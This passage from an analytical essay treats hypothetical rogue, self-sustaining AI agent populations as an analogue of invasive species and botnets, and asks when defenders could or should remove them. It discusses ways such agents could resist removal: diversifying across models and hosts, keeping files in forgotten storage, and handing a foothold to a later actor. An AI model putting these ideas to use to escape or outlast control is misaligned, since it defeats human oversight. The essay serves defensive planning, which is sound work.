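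The "tens rule" is a common rule of thumb that roughly one in ten established species becomes a pest. The ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set it out in 1996, using mostly British evidence. Later research found much higher rates for some groups. In one comparison of Europe and North America, more than half of the established vertebrates went on to spread. The one-in-ten figure also includes species that spread as soon as they arrived, so it isn't the rate at which quiet populations later turn harmful.

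The 2024 study is more useful on what ends a lag. Of the 1,292 species that had established themselves in more than one region, 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others, so whether a plant started slowly depended heavily on where it was. For 553 species with enough records, the researchers compared the climates in which people had found the plant before and after the lag ended. The average climate had shifted significantly for 81% of them. Many may have spread slowly until they reached places that suited them better. To test whether the spread itself could explain the shift, Robeck and colleagues split the histories of plants without a lag in two and found smaller differences between the two parts. But they don't rule out gaps in the records as an explanation.

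### Invasional meltdown

The foothold argument closely resembles an idea in ecology. In 1999 Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed that introduced species can help one another survive or do more damage, so each invasion makes the next one easier or worse. They called this "invasional meltdown". Ecologists had mostly assumed that newcomers compete with each other. Simberloff and Von Holle searched the published studies and found that helpful interactions between introduced species, such as introduced birds spreading the seeds of introduced plants, were at least as common as harmful ones. But they noted that researchers had rarely measured whether such help affected the size of a whole population.

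The evidence since then is mixed. A 2018 review by Raul Braga and colleagues found 150 relevant studies, most of which supported the idea in some form, but few had tested it across whole communities or ecosystems, where a meltdown would have to occur. Many had shown only that one introduced species helped another, a much weaker claim. Simberloff had already acknowledged in 2006 that convincing cases of a full meltdown were scarce.

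In 2015, Sara Kuebbing and Martin Nuñez reviewed 65 studies of interactions between introduced plants and found that most of the interactions were harmful or neutral. In several studies, removing a dominant introduced plant helped other introduced plants grow better. Similarly, if the three hundred rogue agents have already broken into the easiest machines and shut out their rivals, removing them may leave those machines free for a newcomer.

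The strongest case for meltdown comes from Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. Yellow crazy ants arrived there between 1915 and 1934 and attracted little attention until 1989, when people found the first "supercolony", a huge, dense population. The ants feed on a sugary liquid from introduced scale insects and protect the insects in return. They also killed millions of the island's red land crabs, whose diet includes snails.

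Peter Green and colleagues tracked another invader, the giant African land snail, at 750 sites for seven years. They reported in 2011 that the snail was about 250 times as likely to invade a site in an ant supercolony as one in intact forest. Where managers had suppressed the ants, the crabs came back and the snails rarely moved in.

This is almost exactly what the foothold argument predicts, including the benefit of removing the earlier population. But the ants helped the snails only by killing the crabs that would have eaten them. The AI counterpart would be a population that weakened defenders, perhaps by swamping fraud teams with small cases, and the three hundred agents are too few to do that to ordinary fraud teams. Unlike the crabs, defenders might also become more alert in response to a real rogue population.

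### What ended the quiet

The next table includes cases from earlier sections. The counterparts in the last column are possibilities that nobody has seen happen to a self-sustaining rogue population.

| Population | What ended the quiet period | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet | Its operators began supplying ransomware gangs | Agents sell access to a gang |
| Moobot and Andromeda infections | Russian spies started using them | A human group seizes or finds the foothold |
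| Sality | The operator found a new use for it | An owner returns with new instructions |
| Mozi in Pakistan | Probably more vulnerable devices | A new flaw or cheaper hardware gives agents more places to run |
| *Mimosa pigra* | Floods, and land that buffalo had stripped | The same |
| Crazy ants | Uncertain, but scale insects probably supplied the food | Agents find a better source of money or computing |
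| Conficker | Nothing after 2009 | None |

Changed conditions have the clearest counterpart among AI agents. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, newly published flaws gave the agents more machines to take over. Small models that run on cheap devices could do the same on a larger scale, as a warmer climate can open new territory to a plant. Neither change requires the agents to behave differently first, so a defender watching only the agents would get no warning.

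A quiet population could also plausibly turn harmful because someone new takes control of it, but only the malware record supports this. The plant record is a poor guide to such takeovers, since nobody can take control of a patch of mimosa and redirect it. The malware record probably misses some takeovers, because the Moobot and Andromeda cases came to light only when investigators caught the spies involved.

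AI agents differ most from plants and malware in how a population can become better adapted. A plant population has to evolve or be joined by a better-suited variety. Malware needs an author to update it, which is one reason Mozi still relies on old flaws. Agents that rent a hosted model could switch to a better one, and the population might look unchanged from outside.

The lengths of these lags don't carry over to AI agents. A 40-year lag is 40 generations for a plant that lives for one year, while agents that copied themselves weekly would reach 40 generations in about nine months. But counting generations may be just as misleading as counting years, because a lag can end with an outside event such as a flood, which doesn't come sooner for species that breed faster. For agents, the timing probably depends more on how often new models and software flaws appear, which is now every few months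 or more often.

### An existence proof without a frequency

The records of malware and invasive plants both include populations that did little for years and then became much more harmful. Conficker and Mozi show that a population can also persist without this happening. There isn't even a rough frequency for malware, because nobody has counted the botnets that stayed quiet. Plants have been counted well, but the counts measure how often successful invaders started slowly, and there is no established way to convert that into a rate for software.

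The value of $h$, the chance that a surviving population's foothold passes to another actor, is therefore still a guess. The true value could be a tenth of the made-up 0.3 or less and still be consistent with both records.

The records are more useful for deciding when to reassess a quiet population. They suggest doing so when its circumstances change. *Mimosa pigra* had no record of harm for about eighty years before the floods. Similarly, a year of petty fraud by the three hundred agents would be weak evidence about the following year if the model they rent had since improved or they had found a new kind of machine to run on.

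## Whether early removal is decisive

Defenders could wait to remove the three hundred agents until circumstances change, but only if the agents would still be easy to remove then. Premise 5 claims that early removal takes fewer resources than late removal and that its effects last. The first claim mostly bears on whether early removal is necessary, and the second on whether it is sufficient. Whether early removal is worth doing depends on both, and on the resources it takes.

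### Small and large infestations

The usual evidence for acting early comes from weeds. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002), in *When Is Eradication of Exotic Pest Plants a Realistic Goal?*, analysed attempts to wipe out introduced plants in California. EPPO, which coordinates plant protection in Europe and the Mediterranean, gives these success rates for Californian attempts:

| Area to be searched | Share eradicated |
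|---|---|
| Up to 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1 to 100 hectares | About 30% |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25% |

The cost of removing weeds rose so steeply with area that Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success unlikely above 1,000 hectares. Hester, Odom and colleagues compared 12 Australian attempts and found that total effort rose with area but effort per hectare fell.

Nearly all of the drop in eradication success comes at about one hectare. Beyond that, an infestation can grow a hundredfold without becoming much harder to eradicate. If rogue agents followed the same pattern, removing them would stop being easy while there were still only a handful, and three hundred might already be too many.

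An infestation's size and age are easy to confuse, because most weeds spread over time. In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) collected 173 campaigns against introduced plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 50.9% succeeded. Campaigns did better if they began within four years of someone noticing the problem. But the team had earlier tested 136 campaigns with a more conventional statistical method and found that only the extent of the infestation, not reaction time, was significantly related to success.

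This matters for the three hundred agents because their number isn't growing. If size is what makes removal difficult, defenders who wait a year will face the same task as today, but the agents will have run rental scams for another year. The weed figures may also make large infestations look harder to clear than they are, because Pluess and colleagues counted every unfinished campaign as a failure, and large infestations probably take the longest to clear.

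### Why size matters differently for software

The size of a weed infestation can mean the area that needs treatment or the area that people have to search. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* uses the search area when it puts the limit for eradication at about 1,000 hectares. By that measure, three hundred rogue agents are a very large infestation. They occupy very few machines, but defenders may have to check a large share of the millions of ordinary cloud accounts around them.

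Once defenders have found the agents, however, removing many of them can take little more work than removing one. The WannaCry worm checked a particular web address before it spread. On 12 May 2017, the day of the outbreak, the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for about $11, which stopped most of the spread. Similarly, if all three hundred agents rent the same hosted model and the provider can recognise them, it could cut them off at once, even if there were thirty thousand of them.

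How hard a rogue AI population is to remove may depend more on how varied the agents are than on how many there are. A population that relies on one model and one hosting company is easy to remove, but removing one that uses six models and six hosting companies, with some agents on open-weight models, takes many separate actions by different companies. The longer agents last, the more opportunity they have to diversify, so removal could become harder even if the population never grows. This is the best reason to act early against such a population, though nobody has measured how quickly agents diversify.

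A large group may also be more capable. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents that cooperate multiply only above a critical population size, which was 463 in their example. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. With such a threshold, defenders don't have to find every agent. Removing 138 agents from a population of 600 would be enough to start a slow decline, but if there were 3,000, defenders would have to remove 2,538.

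Another common reason weed eradication campaigns fail is that seeds stay alive in the soil for years, according to *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*. An agent's text files could play the same role in a forgotten storage account. Unlike seeds, which eventually die, the files can last as long as somebody pays for the storage, but a person or another agent would have to use them to start the agent again.

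### How long the window stays open

Early removal is necessary only if defenders can act early but not late, so the population's growth rate matters a great deal. If nobody notices a population until it has 100 units, and nobody can remove it once it has 10,000, defenders have about 6.6 doublings in which to act.

| The population doubles every | Time to act |
|---|---|
| Day | 6.6 days |
| Month | 6.6 months |
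| Year | 6.6 years |
| Never | No limit |

If the population doubled daily, as Anthropic estimated for self-replicating agents, the chance for early removal would pass before most companies had detected an intrusion. If it doubled yearly, defenders could reasonably study it for a while before removing it. Early removal is most plausibly necessary when the population doubles roughly monthly, which is slow enough for defenders to respond but too fast for them to wait a year.

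The three hundred agents belong in the last row. They would move to a higher row if a better model let them start multiplying, and defenders might not notice the change for weeks. That is a reason to have a removal plan ready before they start multiplying, but it doesn't show that removal must happen now.

### What takedowns have achieved

Botnets provide better evidence about whether removal lasts. The table includes two rounds of action against "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic.

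| Takedown | Measured effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, June 2014 | 31% fewer infected machines within six weeks | A rewritten but much smaller version appeared in July |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | 94% of its known critical servers disabled by 20 October | Its operators rebuilt it |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Almost no activity for nearly ten months | It returned in November 2021 |
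| 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% fewer attacks, for at most about six weeks | 25 came back, typically within a day |
| 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect on attacks | All 11 came back, typically within two days |

The GameOver Zeus figure comes from the US Justice Department and understates the effect. The department said in July 2014 that all or nearly all the machines still infected were contacting a government-controlled server, so the criminals could no longer use them. Police never caught the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but the botnet did not recover its former size.

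Microsoft, which led the legal action against TrickBot, said 94% of the botnet's known servers had been disabled. The security firm Check Point later counted about 140,000 victims since the takedown. The takedown didn't stop the operators, who still had their code, skills and customers.

Emotet's return is the most relevant case for the foothold argument. In April 2021, police used the servers they had seized to send infected computers an update that removed the malware. That November, TrickBot began installing Emotet on computers it had infected, whereas Emotet had previously installed TrickBot. By March 2022, researchers at the telecoms company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, compared with the earlier figure of 1.6 million, although the two counts used different methods.

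Removing one population may not be enough if another can bring it back. The takedown of Emotet did not remove it for good, but it gave victims ten quieter months, which a defender might value highly.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful measurements of the booter takedowns, based on four independent records of attacks and on traffic to the seized websites. After the first wave, 23 booters never returned, and the sites that did return got 80–90% fewer visits than before. But new, smaller booters appeared, and two large ones that had handled more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves.

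The police probably did not cause all of the drop. The first wave was on 14 December 2022, and attacks often decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit. In the second wave, the typical time between registering a new web address and getting the site back online fell from eight hours to two. The operators had apparently learned from the first wave, though the sample is too small for a reliable test.

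None of these removals came early. GameOver Zeus was nearly three years old, TrickBot was about four, Emotet was about seven, and booters had existed for over a decade, so these cases aren't evidence of whether acting sooner would have worked better. The botnets and booters also had human operators with a reason to rebuild. If defenders removed all three hundred agents, there might be nobody left who wanted them back, so the removal could last longer. That would not help if new rogue agents kept arriving.

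### Refilling an emptied population

Suppose that, as in the earlier reseeding example, $a$ new units arrive each week and defenders remove units at a constant rate of 20% a week. An emptied population then has

$$N(t) = \frac{a}{0.2}\left(1 - e^{-0.2t}\right)$$

units after $t$ weeks. It reaches half its former level when

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{0.2} \approx 3.5 \text{ weeks}.$$

In this model, a population that defenders have emptied is half restored after about three and a half weeks, 90% restored after 11.5 weeks, and 95% restored after 15 weeks. The number of arrivals affects how large the population becomes but not how quickly it returns to its old level. Recovery also takes the same time whether defenders empty the population in its second month or its fifth year.

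With ten arrivals a week, the population normally settles at 50. Emptying it every 13 weeks would reduce the average to about 32. Stopping half the arrivals would reduce it to 25 and keep it there without any takedowns.

*Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* describes weed eradication as removing every individual of a species from an area that it is unlikely to recolonise, so the ability to prevent further entry matters most. Under this definition, even a thorough takedown of a rogue AI population does not count as eradication if more can still enter from the same source.

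But closing the source works slowly. If new arrivals stopped and defenders kept removing 20% a week, about 22 of the 300 agents would still be running after three months. A takedown therefore helps more than closing the source if the later actor arrives soon, but less if it arrives much later. One week after defenders act, a takedown alone leaves the population 82% smaller than it would have been, and closing the source alone leaves it 18% smaller. After 15 weeks, the figures are 5% and 95%. Doing both removes the whole population immediately and prevents it from growing back.

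Removal works much better against a population that replaces its own members and gets no newcomers, because complete removal is then permanent. Even incomplete removal can delay its recovery. In the earlier example, where losses rise with size and the population settles at 100, if defenders missed five units, the population would need about 29 weeks to get back to 50.

Some assets also take longer to replace than the agents themselves. New agents could replace the three hundred fraudsters within months, but their oldest false identities would be months old instead of a year or more. Access to organisations would also take time to rebuild. A takedown aimed at these assets could therefore weaken the foothold even after the number of agents has recovered.

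Removing the three hundred agents early is unlikely to be enough. The removal probably wouldn't last while new agents kept arriving, and even if it did, a later actor might still succeed without the foothold. The main exception is the earlier case in which a model's weights have been copied but the model isn't running. In that case, removing the only agents able to start the model could prevent the whole disaster.

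### What early removal is worth

A defender doesn't need removal to be necessary or sufficient in order to justify it. Early removal is worth doing if

$$\text{cost} < \text{ordinary harm avoided} + r \times p \times v \times L.$$

Here $r$ is the chance that removal still holds when it matters, $p$ is the chance that a later actor arrives, and $L$ is the loss if that actor succeeds. The term $v$ is the foothold's counterfactual value, reduced to allow for the possibility that the population would have died out anyway or never passed anything on. If $r = 0.5$, $p = 5\%$, $v$ is 2 percentage points and $L$ is $1 trillion, the last term is

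$$0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$500 \text{ million}.$$

If $r$ is 0.05, it falls to $50 million. In the refilling model, $r$ is 0.05 when an actor arrives 15 weeks after a takedown that left the source open.

Two percentage points is quite a generous figure for $v$. With the earlier guesses of a 60% chance that the population survives and a 30% chance of a handover, the foothold would have to raise the later actor's chance of success by about 11 points to reach it. The strong actor in the set-up model gained only 5 points, which lowers $v$ to 0.9 points and the $500 million to about $225 million. The middling actor gained 47 points, which raises the $500 million to about $2.1 billion.

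No one has good estimates of any of the four numbers. Someone sceptical might choose $r = 0.05$, $p = 1\%$, $v = 0.1$ points and $L = \$100$ billion, which gives $50,000. Someone worried might choose 0.9, 20%, 10 points and $10 trillion, which gives $180 billion. Neither set of inputs is absurd, yet the second result is more than three million times the first.

Guesses like these are still good enough to decide easy cases. A provider that can close three hundred accounts with a day's work should do it, since even the sceptic's $50,000 would cover the cost. Nobody should shut down much of the world's economy to remove three hundred fraudsters. For a $20 million international operation, the answer depends almost entirely on which guesses one prefers, so the $500 million figure shouldn't persuade anyone, even though it looks precise.

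Observable harm is a better place to start. In the earlier deposit example, the population takes $1.8 million a year. In the refilling model, a single takedown prevents about five weeks of those losses, or $173,000, because the population starts coming back at once. Closing the source would eventually prevent nearly all of the $1.8 million annual loss. Many removals will be worthwhile for this reason alone, and the foothold will affect the decision only when the operation costs more than the ordinary harm it prevents.

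The rule also compares removal with doing nothing, but a real defender could spend the money on other things. Suppose that better security at AI laboratories cut the chance of a later actor arriving from 5% to 4.9%. If that actor had a 30% chance of success and would cause a $1 trillion loss by succeeding, the reduction would be worth $300 million. This is less than the $500 million for a removal that has an even chance of lasting, but six times the $50 million for one that probably won't last.

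### If removal comes too late

The case that early removal is necessary would be stronger if every option against a large population were terrible. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines three such options. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and is an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. He considers only measures that might have global reach and the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

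One way to attack a rogue AI population is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would protect many of the computers inside, and the pulses might damage the electricity grid more than the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

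Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably wouldn't work either. The most practical route might be to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

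The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some could spread and use up the computing power it needs, while others could hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more promising, partly because the hunters could run on whole data centres while their target had to find machines wherever it could. But he calls them highly speculative, and a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape control.

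Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread globally, which makes prevention and advance planning important. This supports acting before a population spreads that far. It gives much weaker support for removing a population holding steady at three hundred, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Banks, hosting companies and model providers also have many ordinary options, most of which would still be available a year from now.

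### Mistakes and borders

Removal can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. On 30 June 2014, Microsoft used a court order to take over 22 web domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals used to control malware. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals' traffic, but its system couldn't handle the load. No-IP said 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

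Rogue agents would be easy to confuse with legitimate ones. If a million customers were running lawful agents alongside the three hundred rogue ones, a filter that caught 95% of rogue agents and wrongly flagged one lawful agent in a thousand would close 285 rogue accounts and 1,000 innocent ones. Closing a stolen account also cuts off its real owner, who may be running a business on it. Some agents are neither clearly rogue nor clearly legitimate, such as one that is still doing what its owner asked months after she stopped paying attention.

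Mistakes like these matter more when defenders act early, because defenders will have less evidence. A simple, reversible measure is therefore a better first step than deletion. For example, a hosting company could freeze an account for two days and ask the owner to confirm their identity. An agent that can create a convincing identity might pass the check, but an innocent customer would lose much less than if the account were deleted.

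Even a correct decision may be hard to carry out across borders. The three hundred agents could use servers in Brazil, a model from an American company and payment services in Singapore while cheating tenants in Germany. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how much common governance they have. In the most open type, agents operate through public infrastructure that no central authority governs, and many controls are beyond the reach of any single organisation. Each company could shut down its own part of the operation, but nobody would be responsible for checking that these shutdowns had together removed the agents.

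Finding out who is responsible also takes time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. Attribution emerged as a key need for any international response. RAND waited until the second round, set about a week later, to tell the players that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. A population that doubled daily would have grown to 128 times its size in that week, while one that doubled monthly would have grown by less than a fifth.

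Cooperation can help, though. Pluess and colleagues found that international campaigns in fields, greenhouses and other man-made settings in Europe and the Americas were more likely to succeed than regional or national ones. They think cross-border cooperation probably contributed. Police forces also acted together in the botnet takedowns, although such operations often take months or years to prepare.

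### What else defenders could do

Defenders have other options besides removal, and each affects a later actor differently.

| Option | Effect on a later actor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the population | Takes away the foothold, at least for a time | Wears off if new agents keep arriving |
| Close the sources | Shrinks the foothold and may stop the actor from escaping | Cannot recall published weights |
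| Harden targets | Lowers the chance of success with or without a foothold | Slow, and the poorest organisations tend to come last |
| Monitor the population | May reveal the actor's arrival | The fraud continues, and a handover can take seconds |

Closing the sources of rogue agents seems to work best against accidental escapes. A laboratory that fixes a leaky test environment reduces the supply of small-time rogue agents and may also stop a more dangerous model from later escaping the same way. Such fixes do little to stop people who deliberately release agents built on open-weight models, but discouraging those people may be cheap. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning that booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds and kept demand for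 attacks on British targets flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

Hardening helps protect against a later actor regardless of where that actor got its help. A hospital that fixes its network is safer from escaped models, whether or not they have a foothold, and from criminal gangs. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a similar argument about superintelligence, that defences that stop an AI when it tries to do harm would also protect against humans who misuse one. The article discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about such defences, but describes the work as difficult. Many organisations still fail to install security fixes for flaws that are months or years old.

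Investigators can gather information by monitoring a population instead of removing it immediately. When police closed the AlphaBay drug market in 2017, many of its users moved to another market, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring it. Investigators who could read the three hundred agents' messages could similarly watch for a newcomer asking for accounts. But they would have to let the fraud continue, and the newcomer might copy a stolen key before they could intervene. Monitoring is easier to defend if investigators can first quietly disable the most dangerous assets, particularly any access to hospitals or GPU servers.

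Defenders may also have to settle for keeping a population small. In 2009, researchers began trying to remove every European green crab from a lagoon near San Francisco. By 2013 they had cut the number from about 125,000 to fewer than 10,000, but a year later it had risen to about 300,000. The adults had been eating the young, so removing most of the adults let far more young crabs survive. UC Davis' *Ted Grosholz overcomes setbacks in efforts to eradicate invasive species* describes the team's alternative, "functional eradication", as keeping numbers low enough to prevent serious damage. For the three hundred agents, that could mean steadily closing accounts and removing any long-term access they gain, without trying to catch every agent.

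### Plans for a response

The "roaches" analysis recommends combining several layers of defence, but calls its own list of countermeasures a starting point that nobody has validated. RAND's exercise and Vermeer's paper also explore what a plan might need, but neither is an adopted government plan. Governments often keep such plans secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether, by December 2026, any government had a plan for removing a rogue AI population.

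Some governments have adopted reporting rules. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. Three hundred agents stealing rental deposits would probably not qualify, and a hosting company or bank that noticed them first would have no duty under this law to report them.
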